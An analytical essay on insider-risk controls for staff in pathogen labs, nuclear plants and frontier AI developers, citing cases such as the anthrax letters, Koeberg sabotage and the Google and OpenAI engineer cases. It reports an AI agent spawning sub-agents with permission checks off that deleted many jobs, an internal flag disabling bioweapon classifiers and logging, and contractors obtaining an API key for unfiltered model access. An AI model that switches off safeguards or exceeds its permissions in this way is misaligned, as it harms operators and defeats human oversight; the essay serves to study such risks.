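# Controls on human staff in high-hazard AI testing and laboratory work

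## Why safety rules cover staff as well as the systems they test

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, plants that process nuclear material and companies that test the most capable AI models all have rules for their own staff. They need these rules as well as technical safeguards, such as sealed cabinets, radiation monitors and software filters, because the people who run the safeguards can misuse them or make mistakes. Employers check applicants' records, limit what each person can access, require a second approval before a dangerous step, log what staff do and have outsiders review the results.

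### High-hazard work in three fields

In high-hazard work, one person's misuse or mistake could do serious harm well beyond the workplace. The nearest official term in biology is "high-consequence research". The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines this as research with intended benefits that uses or creates material, technology or information capable of significant harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. An experiment might qualify because it could make a virus spread more easily or get past a vaccine.

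In nuclear work, the main dangers are theft of material and sabotage that releases radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, covers both at power plants, research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and storage sites.

The AI equivalent is work on frontier models, the most capable models that exist at a given time. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on them, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Evaluators work with a model to find out how dangerous it is, whereas virologists usually know roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before they handle it.

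Much of what staff handle is not yet public. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe companies using their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Some models may never be released. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, writes that Anthropic has a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and is for internal use only.

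Some staff can also access the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can train away its safety measures. Other staff work with a helpful-only model, a version that lacks the usual refusals and that a company keeps in-house for testing and research. Testers need this version because if a model refuses to discuss a virus, they can't tell how much it could have revealed. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols.

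Staff also have access to the flags and permissions that determine whether a filter runs on a given stream of traffic. Outsiders get some of this access too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, organisations that test its models' hacking skills receive pre-release versions with reduced safeguards.

Biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity, which helps in sorting the rules. Biosafety covers the practices and equipment that stop people from accidentally catching or releasing a pathogen. Biosecurity means preventing misuse, including theft, diversion and deliberate release. A sealed cabinet is a biosafety measure, but it does not stop a scientist from carrying a vial home. WHO calls the two inseparable and places inventory control, restricted access and training under both, while personnel reliability falls under biosecurity. Its definition of biosecurity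 also includes accidental loss and accidental unauthorised access, so even the official text does not fully separate accidents from intentional acts.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to a place, material, system or body of knowledge who could do harm with it, on purpose or not. The IAEA lists access, authority and knowledge as three advantages an insider may have over an outside intruder. Any one of these can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters with little access to the plant may still have the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. Insiders can also choose when to act, or spread a theft over time by removing nuclear material in amounts too small for the instruments to register and falsifying the records as they go.

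Safety rules apply to staff of every rank. The IAEA includes everyone from the highest level to the lowest, as well as vendors, contractors, first responders and the regulator's own inspectors. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends that the AI industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Writers on security disagree about whether an insider threat has to be intentional. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as somebody who abuses the trust that came with access. The US National Insider Threat Task Force, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), counts harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". The wider definition is more useful for writing safety rules, because switching off a filter by mistake removes the same protection as switching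 it off on purpose. It covers four rather different kinds of people.

Some staff mean harm, for reasons such as money, ideology, revenge or ego. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders developed hostile intentions only after they had joined.

Other insiders act for someone who has recruited them or has a hold over them. Martin and Mercer see the greatest potential for harm when a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, directs the insider. Some of these insiders only pass on information. It can be hard to tell from outside whether an insider was recruited or acted alone. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reported that the FBI had arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a recording device in a company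 conference room, but the suspicion alone does not establish whom such a device would serve.

Careless insiders can cause harm without intending to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes a case that Anthropic itself disclosed. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

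The remaining kind of staff member means well but is biased. These people break no rule and believe what they write, but they judge the work a little too kindly because they hold shares in the company or have a career or friendship that depends on the result. The IAEA's categories don't cover them, since an honest misjudgement is neither malicious nor unauthorised. They matter a good deal in AI because developers do much of the testing of their own models. Technology companies also fund much of the research on AI safety and security, which Martin and Mercer compare to the tobacco industry's sponsorship of research on smoking.

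An interested party can also influence what an outside checker sees. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office published a letter to OpenAI about an incident with the company's rogue AI agents (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Citing the *New York Times*, the senator wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of an independent audit and given the auditors data on only one week. Even if this allegation is true, it does not establish a motive, because a company might also limit the data if it sincerely thought the other weeks were uninteresting.

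Different controls address different kinds of insider. Vetting means checking a person's identity, record and circumstances before giving them access, and a reliability programme keeps reassessing them afterwards. Least privilege gives each person only the access their current task needs. The two-person rule requires two authorised people for a dangerous step, each able to notice and stop a wrong act by the other.

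| Kind of insider | Controls that bear on it most | Controls that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Reliability programmes, least privilege, two-person rule, logs | Safety training |
| Coerced or recruited | Reliability programmes, confidential ways to report pressure, least privilege, two-person rule | Vetting at hiring, if the approach comes later |
| Careless | Training, safe default settings, least privilege, a second check, monitoring | Background checks |
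| Well-meaning but biased | External evaluators, separation of those who judge from those who gain | Vetting, access limits, logs of unauthorised acts |

No single measure covers all four rows. The two-person rule comes closest, but two colleagues who hold the same shares are likely to have the same blind spot. No measure fully solves the problem in its own row, either. ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness agency, puts the integrity and awareness of people with access first among the things laboratory biosecurity depends on. It also says that reliability measures can reduce the insider risk but cannot eliminate it.

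### Why a safeguard is only as strong as the people who run it

The case for controls on staff rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. A technical safeguard needs installing, repairing and updating, so some people must be able to change it or turn it off.
2. In high-hazard testing that power is part of the daily work. Evaluators need the model without its refusals, and virologists need the live virus.
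3. Somebody also decides where the safeguard applies, and somebody reports whether it works.
4. Any of these people can configure the safeguard wrongly, go round it or misreport it. However good the engineering, the safeguard cannot be more dependable than they are.

As an invented example, suppose that an outsider has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of defeating a filter in a given year. Suppose also that fifty employees can switch it off, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so wrongly in that year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. Making the filter ten times harder to defeat would not reduce this risk from staff.

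The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released its first models protected by classifiers, software filters that block a model from helping with biological weapons. The platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers had no such filters until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic now considers the screening many of them received too weak to stop a would-be weapon maker.

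A flag meant only for internal use had turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so nobody had to defeat the classifiers, and reviewers had no logs to check. On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks without any blocking by biological classifiers.

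In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic published a risk report meant to assess its safeguards and security controls as well as its models. The report rated the risk as very low. Anthropic has since revised that rating to low, explaining that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Within a year, one developer had a wrong setting, a bypass and a mistaken report, though the reporting error was apparently made in good faith.

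There is little evidence that the lapse caused harm. Anthropic had one of its models screen every message that people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic was reviewing its own lapse and used its own model for the first screening, but it volunteered the figures and acknowledged that other, similar gaps are now more likely. Although the case is only weak evidence of how often such failures cause harm, it is good evidence that safeguards can fail because of the people who operate them.

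A technical barrier can sometimes come close to removing the need to trust anyone, when the dangerous thing is absent and no employee can restore it. Uranium at the few per cent enrichment that most power reactors use cannot make a nuclear explosion, whoever holds it. A laboratory that never creates a more transmissible virus has none for its staff to steal, and a model that lacks the skill to help with a weapon is safe in that respect whoever uses it. But someone has to measure the enrichment and test the model, and the need for trust disappears fully only if outsiders can repeat those checks.

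A barrier can also require more than one person to lift it. If switching off the filter takes two of the fifty employees in the earlier example, and they still go wrong independently of one another, the yearly risk falls from about 5 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because two people who work from the same mistaken instruction, or to the same launch date, tend to go wrong together.

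The reliability of day-to-day operators matters much less where nobody can reverse a barrier and outsiders can check it. Dangerous-capability testing hardly ever meets both conditions, because the work consists of running the model with the barrier off.

Another objection is that people run the staff controls too, so if inspectors count as insiders, somebody has to watch the inspectors. I think this regress is a real problem but not a fatal one, because the chain does not have to end in a perfectly trustworthy person. It is enough that no one person's failure can cause the damage alone, and that somebody with a different stake is in a position to notice. Martin and Mercer also say that many personnel-security practices have only a limited basis in empirical evidence.

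### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues offer a framework for judging how exposed an AI company is to AI models that misbehave on their own and to human insiders. They wrote it for the reports on internal model use that developers must produce under rules in California, New York and the EU. Some writers now apply personnel-security ideas to the models themselves. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as insider risks and monitor them continuously, as it does staff with security clearances. Martin and Mercer propose one taxonomy for human and AI insiders.

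For human staff, Delaney and colleagues distinguish three harms:

- **Sabotage of research.** An insider could corrupt training data, training code or the evaluations themselves, so that a later model is unsafe or a dangerous one passes its tests. The effects can build up over time and are hard to detect.
- **Direct misuse.** An insider could use an internal model to develop a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. With a helpful-only model this may take no more than an ordinary login.
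- **Theft of weights.** A copy outside the company is beyond the reach of all the developer's safeguards.

Theft is harder to detect in some fields than in others. An inventory check can reveal stolen plutonium if the thief takes enough of it. A stolen pathogen is much harder to detect this way because, as ASPR points out, a person can grow large quantities from a minimal sample. An inventory check can't detect copied model weights, because the original stays in place.

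Each harm needs means, motive and opportunity. Means are the insider's own skills and resources plus whatever the model adds. An internal model gives staff new power only if it is better than the models anybody can already use. Delaney and colleagues warn that safety arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. Evidence about motive comes from vetting, records of security violations and the number of people the company has flagged for concern, although foreign agents are hard to catch this way.

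Opportunity depends on who can query a model, retrain it or reach its weights, and on whether anyone logs what they do. It is also the factor that employers control most directly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI combines access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring with an insider-risk programme. Claims that opportunity is limited are most convincing when people regularly test the controls by attacking them.

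Delaney and colleagues built the frame for deliberate harm, and it fits that best. The employee whose agents deleted the jobs had no motive to do damage, and a biased reviewer's motive may only be loyalty, so a company that looked only for ill will would miss both. At the other extreme, insiders who work with a state intelligence service are hard to defend against. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its security standard at the time, because stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

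## What insiders have done in laboratories, nuclear plants and AI companies

Court files and official reviews describe serious insider acts in all three fields. The cases are few and differ widely. They are most useful for showing what access each person had, which signs colleagues missed, which control failed and how the act came to light.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that the letters infected at least 22 people, killed five, and left spores in 35 postal facilities and seven buildings on Capitol Hill.

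The FBI first spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million. That August, the FBI and the Justice Department announced that Bruce Ivins, another scientist at the laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters and had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself about a week earlier, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

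Ivins had worked at Fort Detrick for two decades, much of that time on anthrax vaccines. He looked after a flask of spores, labelled RMR-1029, that investigators came to regard as the parent of the spores in the letters, although other people also had access to it. He could enter the containment suite alone and at night. Door records show that he spent long evenings there shortly before the mailings. He said he went there to escape trouble at home. If the FBI is right that he sent the letters, the laboratory was wrong to assume that a senior scientist working alone needed no watching. An inventory of the flask would have helped little, because anthrax can be grown from a tiny sample.

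A panel of behavioural experts, chaired by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, later read Ivins's sealed psychiatric records with a court's permission. It found a long history of mental illness and criminal behaviour, including break-ins at sorority houses, and some of this history predated his hiring by the Army. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it, and that much of it was in medical records the Army could have requested.

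The scientific evidence is weaker than the 2008 announcement suggested. A National Academies committee reviewed it at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. Spores from the letters shared several genetic variants with spores from the flask, which the committee agreed was consistent with the FBI's account. But it concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, partly because the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. The Justice Department replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not on the genetics alone.

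The case matters to anyone running a laboratory, whoever mailed the letters, because the Army had left a man with that history in charge of a large stock of anthrax spores. Later US screening rules tried to close that gap.

Bunn and Sagan accept the FBI's conclusion that Ivins carried out the anthrax attack. They think he mainly wanted to renew national interest in the anthrax threat. An attack would also make his vaccine work more relevant, raise his patent fees and impress a woman he worked with. They class him as a "nonmalicious" insider, arguing that he could have killed far more people had he wanted to. This is a very loose use of the word, and they concede that his errors of judgement were extreme enough to come close to malice. The classification is still useful, because screening for disloyalty or terrorist ties would not have picked out a man who wanted his own field to get more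 attention.

### Theft and sabotage in the nuclear industry

In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African, set off bombs inside the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, including one on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel. He had worked there on contract and had passed plans of the plant to the African National Congress, the banned liberation movement, which asked him to go back and carry out the attack. The plant took him back, and he smuggled in four limpet mines, set the timers and left.

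Nobody was hurt, and no radioactive material was released because the plant had not begun operating. The damage delayed its opening by well over a year. The gate checks had failed to find the mines, and the managers who rehired him did not know what he had done with the plans. The public learned the details from a newspaper account in 1995.

In January 1979, almost four years before Koeberg, David Dale, a contractor's employee at General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole about 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium powder. The plant's manager then received a sample with a letter demanding $100,000 and threatening to scatter the rest in a city. The FBI arrested Dale within days. The low enrichment limited the harm he could threaten. The controls on staff and exits did not stop him from getting the containers off the site, and the managers learned of the theft only from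 Dale.

On 5 August 2014, someone who has not been identified opened a valve at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in Belgium, and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated and shut down, and repairs kept the reactor offline until December. No radiation escaped, because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant.

Only people with a pass to that area could easily have reached the valve, so investigators suspected an insider, but they have not publicly named one. Without a publicly identified culprit, outside researchers cannot study whether there were warning signs. The plant's safeguards failed because they let a person enter such an area alone and unobserved. The operator later restricted solitary work there and added cameras. Reporters also discovered that a contractor who had passed a security check and worked at Doel had gone to fight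 in Syria. He had left long before the sabotage, and nobody has connected him with it.

Insiders play an even larger role in theft. Bunn and Sagan report that an insider committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other thefts, bulk material such as powder went missing without anyone noticing, and they infer that insiders took that too.

Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee at a Russian plant in Podolsk, was one of the first well-documented thieves of nuclear material. In 1992 he stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which is weapons-usable. He took it a little at a time, and the police caught him by chance while investigating some of his acquaintances over another theft. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially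 enough for a bomb. The Russian security service said it had foiled them.

Sabotage has been more common but mostly minor. In a study cited by Bunn and Sagan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. In 2012, staff at the San Onofre plant in California found engine coolant in the oil of a backup diesel generator. The generator would have failed if needed, but the reactors were already shut down. The company's investigators found evidence of possible tampering.

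### Ten lessons from other people's mistakes

Nuclear operators routinely tell one another about accidents, but they had no comparable system for security failures when Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide. The guide tries to fill that gap with cases from spy agencies, armies, banks, casinos and bodyguard units, many of them discussed at a workshop in 2011. Each of its ten lessons begins with "Don't".

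Organisations that regard their staff as a screened elite tend to think that insider threats happen elsewhere, whereas casinos and diamond mines expect some of their staff to steal. After Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, sent troops into the Sikhs' Golden Temple in 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because the move would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader. That October two of the bodyguards, including her personal favourite, killed her. Organisations are particularly likely to overlook the threat from guards, who committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites.

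Background checks are not enough, because people change after hiring and honest people can be coerced. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, two managers had to act together to open the vault. Thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but the court acquitted him. The robbery also illustrates the lesson that insiders can act in groups. Conspiracies among insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in the same database, yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

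The guide is strongest on ignored warnings. Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Removing an officer was slow and unpleasant, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon be someone else's responsibility. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his views would look like discrimination. Detailed files stayed at each base and were destroyed when an officer moved, while the reviews that travelled with him were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was following his emails to a suspected terrorist.

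Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported the remark, although the rules required them to. Yemen later arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97 per cent had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study looked only at saboteurs, so the figure does not show how reliably worrying behaviour identifies one. If a company of 10,000 people had ten future saboteurs, and 5 per cent of the harmless staff also worried somebody at some point, about 500 harmless people would come under suspicion along with the ten saboteurs. Only about one worrying colleague in fifty would be dangerous. Reports of odd behaviour are therefore a good reason to look more closely at someone, but not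 to dismiss them.

Several of the lessons concern equipment and rules that fail in practice. Researchers tested 120 types of tamper-indicating seal and defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the usual inspection. One Russian institute had an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one at the exit from its vault hallway. Every Thursday, the medical-isotope building next door released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff turned it off that day each week, and any insider planning a theft would have known this. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, could search the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

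Paying for good test results can also encourage cheating. The contractor guarding Y-12, a US weapons site in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers to expect. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that recorded laser hits on them. Safety tests in other fields are open to similar cheating when the organisation being tested is paid for a good result and knows the questions beforehand.

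Bunn and Sagan want managers to look for security rules that are pointless or harmful and scrap them. They cite one security expert's estimate that these make up at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation. They also recommend dealing with complaints and bullying bosses. In the computer-sabotage study, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion.

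The final lesson is to prepare for failure. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, the plant's emergency plan described a severe accident as "practically unthinkable", and its operators were poorly prepared for one. Preparation helps more against sabotage than against theft. A plant can keep spare power and cooling ready, but stolen material is very hard to find once it has left the site. A copied AI model is even harder to recover, because the thief can make more copies.

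### Engineers at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and uploaded more than a thousand of them to a personal account over the following year. The files described Google's custom chips and the systems that join thousands of chips together to train AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to the information, which he pasted into a note-taking application on his company laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

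There were signs that something was wrong while Ding was still employed by Google. He became involved with one Chinese start-up and founded another, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China. When Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, he assured the company that he had kept nothing. Google locked his laptop and went back through its logs only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

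The OpenAI case has not reached trial. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the US Department of Justice alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, hid a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found the recorder on or about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government.

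Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that Alfozan worked on a product team. According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room. Security cameras recorded him near it on several dates before the discovery. Prosecutors say the footage also shows him going in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). If so, the door failed as a control. The cameras evidently did not prompt anyone to stop him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI has dismissed him.

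Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also say his own computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets (CNBC, excerpted in Slashdot, 2026, *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released*). A device installed on 28 September could not have made most of those recordings. If the prosecutors are right, the recording went on for weeks by some other means before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

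It is much less clear whom the recordings were for. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who kept trying to recruit him to an AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. They also say that he was days from flying to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official paid for the tickets his wife and son used to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyers respond that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a paternity leave of about two months, and that he has lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview coming up. According to ABC News, prosecutors have not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

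The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, at first considered Alfozan a flight risk. He was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay whatever bail the court set, which he compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November he granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in northern California. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage.

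Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that the complaint does not allege spying. It accuses Alfozan only of intercepting conversations or trying to, which carries up to five years in prison. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, however, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats. His lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, while the prosecutors say their investigation is not over. A conviction on this charge would not show whether a foreign state was involved.

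### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Most of these acts were bound to be noticed. Koeberg's bombs exploded, Doel's turbine stopped, the anthrax letters made people ill and the Wilmington thief wrote to the manager. An insider who wants to stay hidden avoids drawing such attention, and Smirnov might have remained unknown if the police had not been investigating something else. The record therefore underrepresents quiet acts relative to dramatic ones, and nobody can say by how much.

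The finding that nuclear thieves nearly always have inside help is a good argument for controls on staff, but it does not show how likely any given employee is to steal. Estimating that would require the number of people who had access and never misused it, as well as the number of thefts that nobody noticed. Fences and guards may also explain part of the pattern. If they stop most outsiders, the thefts that succeed will be the ones with inside help, however honest the average worker is. Bunn and Sagan say that serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security, and they base their argument on how bad the consequences could be.

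A case also cannot prove that a different control would have worked. An ignored warning looks obvious after a disaster, but nobody writes up the laboratories where a similar warning was not followed by one. Cases are much better at showing that a control can fail. One robbery is enough to show that coercion can defeat a rule requiring two people, and one engineer with a note-taking application is enough to show a gap in a company's monitoring of file transfers. The trial of the 120 seals is better evidence than any of these cases, because the researchers chose the seals before they knew which would fail.

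The AI cases are also limited in that they concern information. A jury found that Ding stole designs for computing systems, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. Neither case involves a catastrophe, and neither man is accused of copying model weights or using a dangerous model to build a weapon or attack a network. The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work came closer to that kind of misuse, though the company's review found nothing clearly concerning.

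It is only slightly reassuring that these cases include nothing worse, because neither AI company quickly noticed an employee who was taking, or allegedly taking, its secrets. If someone asked a helpful-only model for advice on a pathogen, no vial would go missing, and there would be no transcript where logging was off.

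## Vetting staff and reassessing them over time

An employer can vet people before giving them access and keep reassessing them afterwards. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that the people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had passed the initial vetting.

In the United States, only registered laboratories may hold the pathogens and toxins known as select agents, and everyone with access to them must pass an FBI check. Laboratories with the most dangerous of these agents must also keep reassessing their staff. Military laboratories and nuclear weapons sites go much further, requiring regular medical reviews and drug tests.

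### The FBI check for select agents

Before 2001, US rules on select agents mostly covered shipping. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed laws that barred certain people from access to the agents. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) describes the process. The report is by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

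Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about criminal history, illegal drugs, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then conducts a security risk assessment, searching federal databases for criminal records, possible terrorist ties and immigration status, and investigating further if necessary. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's inspection service then decides whether to approve access.

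According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent, so even a laboratory that only stores vials needs approval for anyone who can get into the freezer.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 bars anyone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one;
- is a fugitive from justice;
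- unlawfully uses a controlled drug;
- is in the country illegally;
- has been "adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution;
- is a national of a country that has repeatedly supported international terrorism, unless they are a lawful permanent resident of the United States;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces.

A second law, passed in 2002, adds people whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing certain terrorist crimes, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organisation, or being a foreign agent. In 2009 NSABB pointed out that the terrorist crimes had to cross national boundaries and asked the government to cover domestic terrorism too.

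According to the National Research Council, the mental-health category does not disqualify people simply for having depression or bipolar disorder, or for seeking treatment or entering hospital voluntarily. A scientist with a troubled history but no court order or conviction, like Bruce Ivins for most of his career, would therefore pass the screening.

The categories are otherwise strict, and an old conviction counts for ever, whatever the circumstances. Officials who grant security clearances, by contrast, can consider how long ago an offence took place and how the person has behaved since. In 2009 an appeal could only correct factual errors, so the council's committee wanted appeals to take these factors into account.

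Very few applicants fail. At the time of the committee's report, the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or about 0.6 per cent. Fifty-eight people appealed and 22 won. If those appeals succeeded because of factual errors, about one rejection in nine was a mistake. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that it denied access to 18 people in 2024.

NSABB took the low failure rate as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people, or that the prospect of an FBI check deterred them. The National Research Council observed that a check that was too lax would also reject very few people, and that nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied. The Council's reading is safer, since a low failure rate could result from either a good applicant pool or a weak check.

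An approval lasted five years in 2009, and a 2012 rule shortened this to three. Between approvals, the FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest and fingerprint an approved person. By 2009 it had also begun comparing approved people's names with its terrorism watchlist and other databases about every six months. These checks don't detect a scientist who becomes desperate or angry without attracting official attention.

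### Suitability checks for Tier 1 agents

Both 2009 reports urged the government to stop applying the same controls to every select agent. The 2012 rule created a Tier 1 group for the agents that pose the greatest risk of misuse, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep monitoring their suitability afterwards. It must also give staff a way to report incidents or conditions, their own or a colleague's, that could affect safe and secure work, and train them to use it.

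The rule leaves most of the method to the laboratory. The University of Louisville's *Medical Surveillance Questionnaire* asks Tier 1 staff whether any change in their health or medication over the past year has adversely affected their ability to work safely with the agents. A question like this lets someone who is struggling say so, but a person with something to hide can tick "no".

Boston University continually assesses staff reliability as part of its high-containment laboratory's internal operations, under a policy based partly on NSABB's 2009 and 2011 reports. In 2009 the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), which runs the Galveston National Laboratory, had no single reliability programme. UTMB said it combined the FBI assessment with a commercial background check and a drug screen at hiring. Staff in its biosafety level 4 (highest-containment) laboratory repeated the drug screen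 every three years.

### How a full reliability programme works

The Army set up its biological reliability programme after an inspector general reviewed its laboratories in 2001, and modelled it on its chemical programme. The U.S. Army's *The Army Biological Personnel Reliability Program* (2009) put enrolment at over 600 people. A later instruction, the Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins (BSAT)* (2016), tied personnel reliability to Tier 1 agents. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or with the quantities of nuclear material that need the strictest protection.

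Both programmes begin by designating the posts they cover. The Army's list includes scientists who can reach agents without an escort, as well as security guards, drivers and the people who issue keys and access cards. The Energy Department's list also includes people who know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments.

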